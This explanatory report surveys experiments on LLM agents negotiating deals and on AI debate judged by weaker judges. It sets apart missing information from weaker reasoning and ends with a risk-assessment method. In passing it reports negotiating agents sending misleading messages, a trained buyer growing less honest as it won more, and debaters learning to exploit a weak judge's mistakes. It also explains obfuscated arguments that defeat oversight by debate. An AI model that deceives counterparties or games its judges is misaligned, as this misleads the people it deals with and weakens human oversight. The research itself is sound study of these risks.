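Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller. The buyer's advantage was even larger when Qwen3-Max negotiated against itself, with the buying copy taking 91.4% of the surplus. A general lack of ability would not explain this result, because the same model was on both sides. A tendency to concede when selling fits better. Liang and Xu cannot say what in the companies' training produced these habits.

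The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini is better evidence about ability, because the two models come from one company and probably have more similar habits. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also provides better evidence about ability, because it tests six Qwen2.5 models that range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

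### Why the seller's model may matter more

Zhu and colleagues also had nine models from three companies negotiate the prices of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the buyer's budget.

The choice of seller model made far more difference than the choice of buyer model. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by up to 14.9 points across seller models. Zhu and colleagues also compared weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the group. Replacing a DeepSeek-R1 seller with a weaker model cut the seller's revenue by 7–14%, while replacing a DeepSeek-R1 buyer raised the price by only 1–2%. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that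 all the pairings completed.

One possible reason is that the retail price gave both sides a starting point. A good seller could refuse to move far from it, but a good buyer still needed the seller to give way. The difference was smaller in other experiments. In Liang and Xu's experiment, changing the seller's model moved the split by about 11 points on average, and changing the buyer's moved it by about 7. In Project Deal, the two effects were nearly equal.

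### Telling the supplier more

Experiments on knowledge keep the model the same and change what one side is told. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports a test with a supplier that knows its production cost and a purchaser that knows the most it can pay. These figures are $40 and $120 in one version and $70 and $150 in the other, so the surplus is always $80. The supplier learns progressively more:

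1. nothing beyond its own cost
2. a vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry
3. confirmation of the hurry, and that the purchaser has no other supplier
4. all of this, plus the most the purchaser can pay

The supplier's share of the surplus was highest at the fourth level, at 56% in the first version and 68% in the second. Economists would expect this, but the results at the intermediate levels were uneven. The vague hint slightly reduced the supplier's share in the first version and increased it in the second. At the third level of the second version, the two sides almost never agreed.

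Each condition had only three runs, so much of the unevenness could be due to chance. The supplier's share also covers only completed deals, so it leaves out losses from failing to agree.

### When knowing more makes an agent worse off

Two larger experiments found the opposite of what economists would expect. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model trade cheap groceries and household goods over up to six rounds. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. An agent that didn't know the other side's price limit still knew the range it came from. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00.

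The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus, based on 80 negotiations per model in each condition:

| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 67% | 50% |
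| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 64% | 43% |

Negotiators did worse when only they were told the other side's limit, by 15 to 19 percentage points for sellers and 6 to 21 points for buyers.

An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit often opens with a price the other side could never accept. This happened in about two-thirds of negotiations with one uninformed side, but in only 5–7% when both sides knew both limits. The informed agent could see that a deal was possible, so it opened more softly and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's position to a commitment. Like a player in the game of chicken who always goes straight, the agent makes a demand that the other side has to work around, though it does so unintentionally because it doesn't know it is asking too much.

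A perfect reasoner would not lose from secretly learning the other side's limit, because it could ignore the information and bargain as before. The loss therefore comes from how these models use what they know. The informed agents tried to exploit the information by sending misleading messages, but this did not get them better prices. A separate model judging the conversations rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

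The reversal may depend on the set-up. In these games the two ranges never overlap, so even an uninformed agent can be sure that a deal is possible. The reversal also did not appear in an older and smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

### Knowing what a buyer wants

In the second experiment, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a more complicated deal, a car sale with ten terms such as the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side cares about some terms more than others, so a seller who knows that a buyer badly wants a red car can offer one in exchange for a higher price.

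Depending on the condition, neither side, one side or both received a ranked list of what the other cared about. Scores run from 0, the point where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract:

| Who receives the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
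| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its margin of random error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its margin and could be due to chance.

The scores appear to cover only completed deals, and more negotiations failed when the seller had the list. If each failure counts as 0, the buyer's average barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. This makes the buyer's gain less certain, but the seller got no benefit from knowing more, whether or not failures are counted.

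Cosentino and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model of car or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

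The researchers tried to fix this by making both agents name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. The deals became no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%. The agents could describe sensible exchanges but didn't fit them into a plan for the whole negotiation.

A risk assessor who counted the list as an advantage for the seller would therefore have made the wrong prediction for this model.

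Some test designers avoid the problem by programming the informed side with fixed rules. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, if the agent reveals the worst price it would accept, the programmed opponent offers exactly that price and never changes its offer. Running the same negotiation with and without the revealing sentence shows how much the agent loses when its opponent makes full use of the information. Current language models often don't make full use of it.

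Buyers can also do well against better-informed sellers because the sellers compete. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which an expert, like a mechanic, knows what service the customer needs and the customer doesn't. In nearly all conditions, AI customers ended up better off than human customers had in an earlier experiment, largely because AI experts charged much less. This comparison doesn't measure how much the experts gained from knowing more, which would require a comparison with AI customers who knew as much as the experts.

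### Bargaining position

A third group of experiments changes an agent's bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the buyer of a house can pay up to $235,000 and the seller will accept as little as $225,000. In some scenarios one side is in a hurry and has no alternatives, and in others it has plenty of time and alternatives. Each side knows its own circumstances.

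These differences had little effect on four small OpenAI models. When the models also had details about the house and neighbouring sales, the median price was $235,000 between two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, whether the buyer was strong or weak, and $225,000 between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, whether the seller was strong or weak. In an earlier study of the same house, people without the added pressures typically settled at $230,000.

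The buyer's instructions named a target price of $225,000, which was also the seller's lowest acceptable price. A buyer that opened at that price and stayed there was following its instructions, which is a simpler explanation for the low prices than poor reasoning about leverage.

Newer models do respond to a weak bargaining position, at least when they are told about it as a number. Liang and Xu told both sides how much value they would lose with each round of delay. A deal kept 90% of its value from one round to the next for a patient agent, but only 40% for an impatient one. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when the seller was the impatient side and about 26% when the buyer was. That difference of about 40 points is more than twice the largest difference due to the choice of model.

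*TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, also found that stronger models gained less when they were under more time pressure than their opponent, although the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same.

### Ability and knowledge together

The table sorts the results so far by ability and knowledge. "Empty" marks combinations that none of these experiments tested with ordinary models.

| | Neither side has an information advantage | One side knows more |
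|---|---|---|
| **Same model on both sides** | Miceli-Barone and colleagues: a roughly even split when both limits are known | Miceli-Barone and colleagues: the side that knows less gains. Cosentino and colleagues: informing the seller doesn't help the seller. *Emergent Risks*: a fully informed supplier gets up to 68% |
| **Stronger model against weaker** | Anthropic: the stronger model gains when each side knows only its own limits. **Empty** when both know both limits | Liang and Xu: the stronger model gains in either role when the buyer knows more. **Empty** when the seller knows more |

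The empty combination in the left-hand column would be the most useful to fill. An experimenter could carry out the disclosure test by repeating Project Deal and showing every agent both owners' price limits. If Opus still got better prices than Haiku, its advantage could not come from hidden limits.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues come close to it with a model that they trained to bargain. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, as a buyer, for the share of the surplus it won from an untrained copy of itself. They then tested the trained buyer with different information on each side. The table shows how many percentage points of the surplus it gained over an untrained buyer in the same situation, for two training methods:

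| Who knows the other side's limit | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +22 | +22 |
| Only the trained buyer | +34 | +37 |
| Only the untrained seller | +13 | +10 |
| Neither | +14 | +10 |

The trained buyer still gained 22 points when both sides knew both price limits, so it had no private price to discover or hide. This is the clearest evidence here that a difference in ability affects the split even when agents have the same facts. The buyer also gained when only the seller had the extra information.

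The gain was largest when the trained buyer was also the better-informed side, which suggests that skill and knowledge reinforce each other. But the buyer was trained in that situation, so practice may explain part of the difference.

Training an agent can also harm its counterpart. When the researchers instead trained the seller with the second method, the average price rose above the most the untrained buyers should have paid, so the buyers lost money on average.

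### When ability becomes information

A stronger model may do better by getting the weaker one to reveal private facts. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers often asked early on what the buyer could spend. Many buyers told them, despite instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary. The sellers then based their offers on that number, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers paid it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, several of the small models revealed their lowest acceptable price when selling.

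In such cases the two sides start with equivalent private information, and an information asymmetry develops as they talk. Haiku may have lost money this way in Project Deal. The original cause would still be a capability gap, because a more careful agent would have kept quiet, but the loss would depend on a fact that the other side shouldn't have had.

An agent can also reveal private information without stating it. According to *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), an opponent can estimate a buyer's budget from its offers, concession sizes and reply times. The paper proposes adding carefully chosen randomness to the buyer's behaviour, which made the opponent's estimates 43–50% less accurate without worsening the buyer's deals.

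The trained buyer gained even when both limits were known, so extracting information from the seller cannot explain all of its success. In a separate test where the buyer already knew the seller's limit, it lowered the price by 22% of the surplus with messages and by only 1% without them. It was probably persuading the seller rather than learning from it.

### Habits, samples and older models

The stronger model in a pair may also differ in disposition. Opus opened at $60 for the ruby and Haiku at $40, which could reflect a better estimate of what buyers would pay or just a bolder style. The weak effect of aggressive instructions in Project Deal is slight evidence against a difference in style, but telling a model to be bold may not change the habits that affect its results. During training, the buyer became less honest as it became more successful, so its gains reflect both skill and willingness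 to mislead.

The experiments on knowledge have the opposite problem, because they use the same model on both sides. This removes differences in ability but also gives both sides the same habits. A seller that concedes too easily may look worse against a buyer that never does. Cosentino and colleagues got a similar result for informed sellers with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, but it again played both sides. None of these experiments gives the private facts to a model known to bargain hard and then tests it against a range of opponents.

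Project Deal is the only one of these experiments with real owners and real goods, and its participants were 69 volunteers from one AI company. The simulations are larger but involve simple deals and no lasting relationships, so an agent that misleads its opponent faces no later consequences. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the negotiators tested here. They may be better at using private facts, in which case the side that knows more would start to gain, as economists expect.

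## Debate experiments with judges who know less or reason less well

Research on *debate* separates the two asymmetries more cleanly than the negotiation experiments do. In a debate, two strong AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which answer is right. Researchers can create an information asymmetry by hiding from the judge a text that the debaters have read, or a capability asymmetry by showing the judge everything and choosing a judge that reasons less well than the debaters.

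Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant normally has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Experimenters also compare debate with a judge who answers without help.

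### A judge who hasn't read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Only the debaters could read the story. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The best AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the debaters, so it differed from them only in what it knew.

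| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also in effect ran the disclosure test by letting the AI judge read the story, and it scored 92.5%. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from the missing text. Debate made up about 60% of the difference between its scores with and without the story.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote the passages that seem to support it and leave out the rest. In a debate, the opponent can quote the omitted passages. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In about three-quarters of the mistaken consultancies, they had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

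### A judge who has all the facts

Khan and colleagues had less success when they hid no information from the judge. They asked Claude 2 to judge debates between stronger GPT-4 models on tasks such as exam questions, and Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They report this result only briefly, and suspect that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the difference on a larger scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine tasks in front of four AI judges. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. Another five, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, hid nothing. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone:

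| Judge | Text hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The ninth task used images, which the judge could also see, and debate again made no clear difference.

The two judges in the middle rows provide the best test of a capability gap, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to learn anything from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. When nothing is hidden, a perfect reasoner would learn nothing new from a transcript, so a transcript can help only by increasing the judge's usable information. That benefit was small or absent for the two judges in the middle rows.

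Debate still beat consultancy in all three kinds of task. But in tasks with a hidden text, every judge, including the weakest, did best by reading the text directly.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. In the five tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, but the judge tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer and argued against an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones.

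### Quotations and chains of reasoning

One explanation for these results is that a judge can check a quotation without following the argument around it. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a captain knew her ship was damaged, and one quotes the line in which the engineer tells her. Once the program has verified the line, the judge only has to read it. If they disagree instead about a twelve-step deduction, and one objects that the seventh step doesn't follow, the judge has to work through that step. A judge who reasons badly can't tell a good objection from a bad one.

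Khan and colleagues found evidence for this by removing parts of the debate. Their AI judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Arguing gave the debater with the wrong answer a chance to explain away the evidence.

The judges' mistakes also differed between the two kinds of task. When people misjudged debates about the stories, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases, and the judge had made an invalid logical step in only 2%. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged on a logic task, and 11 of the mistakes came from the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge didn't use this.

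The distinction between what a judge can check and what it has to follow as an argument differs from the distinction between information and capability. Some hard reasoning produces a result that is easy to check, such as an input that makes a program fail, while some facts have no text to quote. Khan and colleagues give the example of things a model learned in training and may be unable to trace to a source. They limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can offer verified evidence, because otherwise the dishonest debater could invent its own version of the story.

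### People and AI judges on unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes debates without hidden information or verified quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

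The study included 507 people in five versions of the experiment, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. In the ordinary debate version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the main result comes from a fairly small group.

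Results for AI judges varied:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

The people and the weaker AI models contrasted in the paper's title also differed in what they knew. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, which would explain their high starting scores, but most of the people had not seen them before. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They also note that their questions were hard because they required specialised facts, not long reasoning.

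The human result is therefore weak evidence that debate can close a capability gap. Most participants could have answered correctly if a source they trusted had told them the relevant fact, so by the disclosure test they mainly lacked information. The result still suggests that debate can pass on some facts without verified quotations, though less reliably than in the story experiments.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. When they combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The same method produced no significant gain for AI judges.

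### When a critic helps

Nearly the same team published two studies in 2026 with very different conclusions about judges who can see everything. In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on programming tasks and grid puzzles. Debaters could choose their own positions, and in half of the comparisons two debaters each wrote a solution. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. Verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments usually worked at least as well as debate or consultancy.

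Debate did most harm when both solutions were wrong. In those cases on the programming tasks, GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's solutions correctly only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two separate consultants. Elasky and Nakasako think that when the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections, it concluded that one of them must be right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported better results with a different format. One model, the *proposer*, writes a solution. A second, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Their June paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added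 three pairings on mathematics problems.

The table gives *macro-F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 61% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
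| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
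| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. One of these was gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Debate beat consultancy there because the proposer's one-sided explanations made the judge's verdicts worse.

Elasky and colleagues conclude from the first five pairings that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. They reviewed samples of correct verdicts on the programming tasks to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it often summarised the critic's view instead. The judge in the successful Qwen pairing had done so in 99% of consultancies and 98% of debates.

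Even that judge depended heavily on the critic. Its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap arises because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers think that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without scrutiny. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference in the May experiments. The judge seems to benefit mainly from adopting the verdict of a critic that reasons better than it does.

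The change of format explains part of the difference between February and May. Debaters who each argue for their own solution have little reason to examine the other's. But the February study also included debates with one proposer and a critic, and its totals imply that consultancy won five of those eight comparisons. The judges' ability probably mattered too. The February judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B again failed to benefit in the later experiments, and the judges that benefited most were much stronger. The February programming tasks were also fairly easy, so critics had few mistakes to find. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the three successful pairings of the May study, so the new scoring method does not explain the difference.

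A commenter objected that this format isn't really debate, because the critic can agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial. Their results therefore show the value of an independent second opinion, but are weaker evidence of what happens when a strong model tries to mislead the judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the original theory of debate, the judge only has to check one small part of the argument. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check, as the verifier in an interactive proof checks a single value at the end. A weak judge can settle questions far beyond its own ability, provided the honest debater can find the false step.

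An *obfuscated argument* contains a false step that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast mathematical test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The judge doesn't understand the test and can only check individual divisions.

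The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one, so it has a 1% chance of disputing the false claim. Even if it guesses correctly, the dishonest debater can split that range into 100 smaller ones. The judge will probably believe a falsehood, although both debaters are equally capable and everyone can see the number.

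Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to reduce this problem. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones. The *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover then has to challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

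In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. If we treat the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the prover hasn't established that the number is prime. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong.

The estimator could respond in the same way to an honest prover whose 100 claims are all true. The prover would then have to win arguments about differences of one percentage point. The method's guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small changes in probability. An honest debater can win these with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

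The experiments with AI judges don't test this theory, because the judges read whole transcripts instead of checking one small claim. The logic debates that Kenton and colleagues examined also failed for a different reason, which is that the honest debater often found the flaw but the judge didn't recognise it. A better judge could fix that, but a slightly better judge wouldn't help with an obfuscated argument, because neither debater can show the judge the flaw.

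### From judging a debate to making a deal

A weak agent considering a strong agent's offer is like a judge because it must evaluate claims from an agent that knows more or reasons better. But it usually hears from only one strong agent, so its situation is closer to consultancy than to debate. That is a bad sign, because consultancy barely helped the AI judges in the story experiments, and more persuasive consultants misled them more often. A rival supplier could act as the second debater, but both suppliers may benefit from high prices, whereas in an ordinary debate one debater wins only if the other loses.

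The judge also has no stake in the outcome, and the researchers choose the questions. In a negotiation, the strong agent chooses its own offers and profits directly from the weak agent's mistakes. A fair price is harder to identify than the right answer to a two-option question.

The debaters in these experiments may also have been unusually poor liars, because their developers had trained them to be honest. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who couldn't program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too bad at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions. An agent trained to win deals might deceive much more skilfully.

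Training for persuasion can have this effect. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, repeatedly selected the debate instructions that won most often before a judge who couldn't see the text. Verdicts were generally more accurate when the instructions were more persuasive, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. But in the last two generations of one 20-generation run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

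The advantage of checkable evidence is more likely to carry over to negotiation. If a supplier says that its costs have risen, even a weak buyer can check the claim against an invoice from a source it trusts. But to check a claim that the clauses of a five-year contract on balance favour the buyer, it has to follow the reasoning or ask a more capable critic. The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues had no reason to mislead the judge. A buyer that accepts its critic's opinion without checking it, as those judges seem to have done, would be easy to exploit if the supplier could influence the critic.

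## How to tell the two apart in a risk assessment, and what helps against each

A company that plans to let an AI agent negotiate for it can run the disclosure test as an experiment. An assessor simulates the negotiations the agent will face, changes what each side knows or which model it uses, and measures how the outcome changes. This shows how much the company would lose from missing facts and how much from weaker reasoning. The distinction matters because many remedies work well against only one of these problems.

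### Four versions of the same negotiation

The assessor first chooses an outcome to measure, such as the buyer's gain per order in dollars, and counts failed deals as zero. The next step is to run the negotiation many times in four versions:

1. as planned, with the expected differences in facts and models
2. with the same facts on both sides
3. with the same model and the same compute on both sides
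4. with the same facts and the same model on both sides

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) provide a template for equalising what agents know. They had copies of ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, trade resources, haggle over prices and bid in auctions, and changed only how much each agent's prompt disclosed about the others. They also tested pairs of different models but reported only how well each pair did together, so an assessor who wants to know which model did better has to record each side's result separately.

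Upgrading the weaker agent to match the stronger one shows how much a better model would be worth to the weaker agent's owner. Downgrading the stronger agent to match the weaker one shows whether the stronger agent is exploiting it, because exploitation means that the weaker agent does worse than it would against an opponent of its own ability.

The agents' instructions have to stay the same throughout. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience each agent was told to show accounted for 90% of the variation that their design produced in the division of the surplus. A company that tells its agent to close deals quickly could easily mistake the result for a weakness of the model.

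The assessor should also swap the models' roles, so that each one both buys and sells. A model that does badly only as a buyer probably tends to concede in that role, while one that does badly in both roles is more likely to be weaker overall. Which side makes the first offer can matter even more. When Erdogan and colleagues allowed only one offer and one reply, and both sides knew both price limits, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to one. Each side should therefore open half of the negotiations.

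A company often doesn't know which model its counterparties use or what they know, so it can test its agent against several strong models, with and without the facts a counterparty could plausibly obtain. The best-informed opponent may not be the most dangerous, because some models bargain worse when they know the other side's limit.

### An invented example

Suppose a restaurant chain's agent buys cooking oil from a wholesaler's agent. An order costs the wholesaler $400 and is worth $500 to the chain, so there is a surplus of $100 to divide. The wholesaler's agent uses a stronger model. It also knows the chain's limit of $500 from old sales records, while the chain's agent doesn't know the wholesaler's cost. All the figures in this example are invented. The table shows the chain's average gain per order:

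| | Only the seller knows both limits | Both know both limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has the weaker model** | $15 (as planned) | $35 |
| **Buyer has the seller's model** | $40 | $50 |

The chain gains $15 per order under the current plan and would gain $50 if both differences disappeared, so together they cost it $35. In the disclosure test, which compares the two figures in the top row, telling the chain's agent the wholesaler's cost raises the chain's gain from $15 to $35. The remaining $15 shortfall comes from the weaker model.

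The information gap alone costs $10, which is the difference between the two figures in the bottom row. The capability gap alone costs $15. That leaves $10 of the total unexplained:

35 − 10 − 15 = 10

This last $10 is the *interaction*, the extra loss that occurs only when both gaps are present. It could arise because a stronger seller makes better use of the chain's limit, while a weaker buyer is worse at guessing the wholesaler's cost from its offers.

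Because of the interaction, the value of each remedy depends on whether the chain has already adopted the other. Cost data are worth $20 per order to the weaker agent but only $10 to the stronger one. Suppose the data cost $12 per order and the better model costs $8. Buying only the data brings a net gain of $8 per order, buying only the model brings $17, and buying both brings $15, so the chain should buy only the model.

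An assessor who wants a single figure for each cause can use a *Shapley decomposition*, as Liang and Xu did for their 90% figure. It averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could happen. Equalising the facts gains $20 if it comes first and $10 if it comes second, an average of $15. Equalising the models gains $25 if it comes first and $15 if it comes second, an average of $20. The averages add up to the full $35 only because the method splits the interaction equally between the causes, which is a convention and not a finding about causes.

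The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the weaker agent can hardly use the cost data, so the data raises its gain only from $15 to $17. The information gap still costs $10 on its own, but the capability gap now costs $33, and the interaction is −$8. The data would be almost useless to the chain until it had a better model. Something like this may happen in practice, since the sellers that Cosentino and colleagues studied correctly identified what buyers wanted but gained nothing from it.

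Measuring an interaction takes many runs, because the estimate combines the random error of four averages. If the chain's gain typically varies by $20 from one negotiation to the next, 256 runs of each version give an estimate with a standard error of about $2.50. With three runs of each, as in the supplier test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, the standard error would be about $23, more than twice the effect.

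If the chain still gained only $30 after the assessor had given both sides the same facts and the same model, the cause would be something else, such as having only one possible supplier. The remedy would then be to find another supplier.

### Supplying the missing facts

Disclosure is the obvious remedy for an information gap, but it can fail against a capability gap because a rule that makes both sides reveal their facts also gives the stronger agent more information to exploit. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs both figures to negotiate well, but a seller's agent that learns the $1,000 limit knows how high it can push the price.

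Their trading experiment shows how giving agents more detail about each other's preferences can reduce their total gain. Two agents exchanged resources that they valued differently, and in some markets one of them could profit from a deal that was worse for the pair as a whole. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to do this, the two GPT-6 Sol agents together made an average of 0.63 counteroffers proposing such deals per negotiation when they knew only which resource the other preferred, and 1.50 when they knew the exact values. With exact values, the second agent's gain was higher by 11.1% of the largest possible total, while the first agent's was lower by 22.5%. Both agents were copies of one model, so the harm didn't require a capability gap. A stronger agent would probably be better at spotting these opportunities, but the experiment didn't test that.

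Disclosure was more useful when good deals were harder to find. With ten resources to exchange instead of two, all ten models made better proposals with exact values than with rankings, and nine also achieved higher total gains. But a weak agent may not be able to use what it receives. A supplier that hands over ten years of invoices has disclosed its costs, but an agent that cannot analyse them may learn almost nothing.

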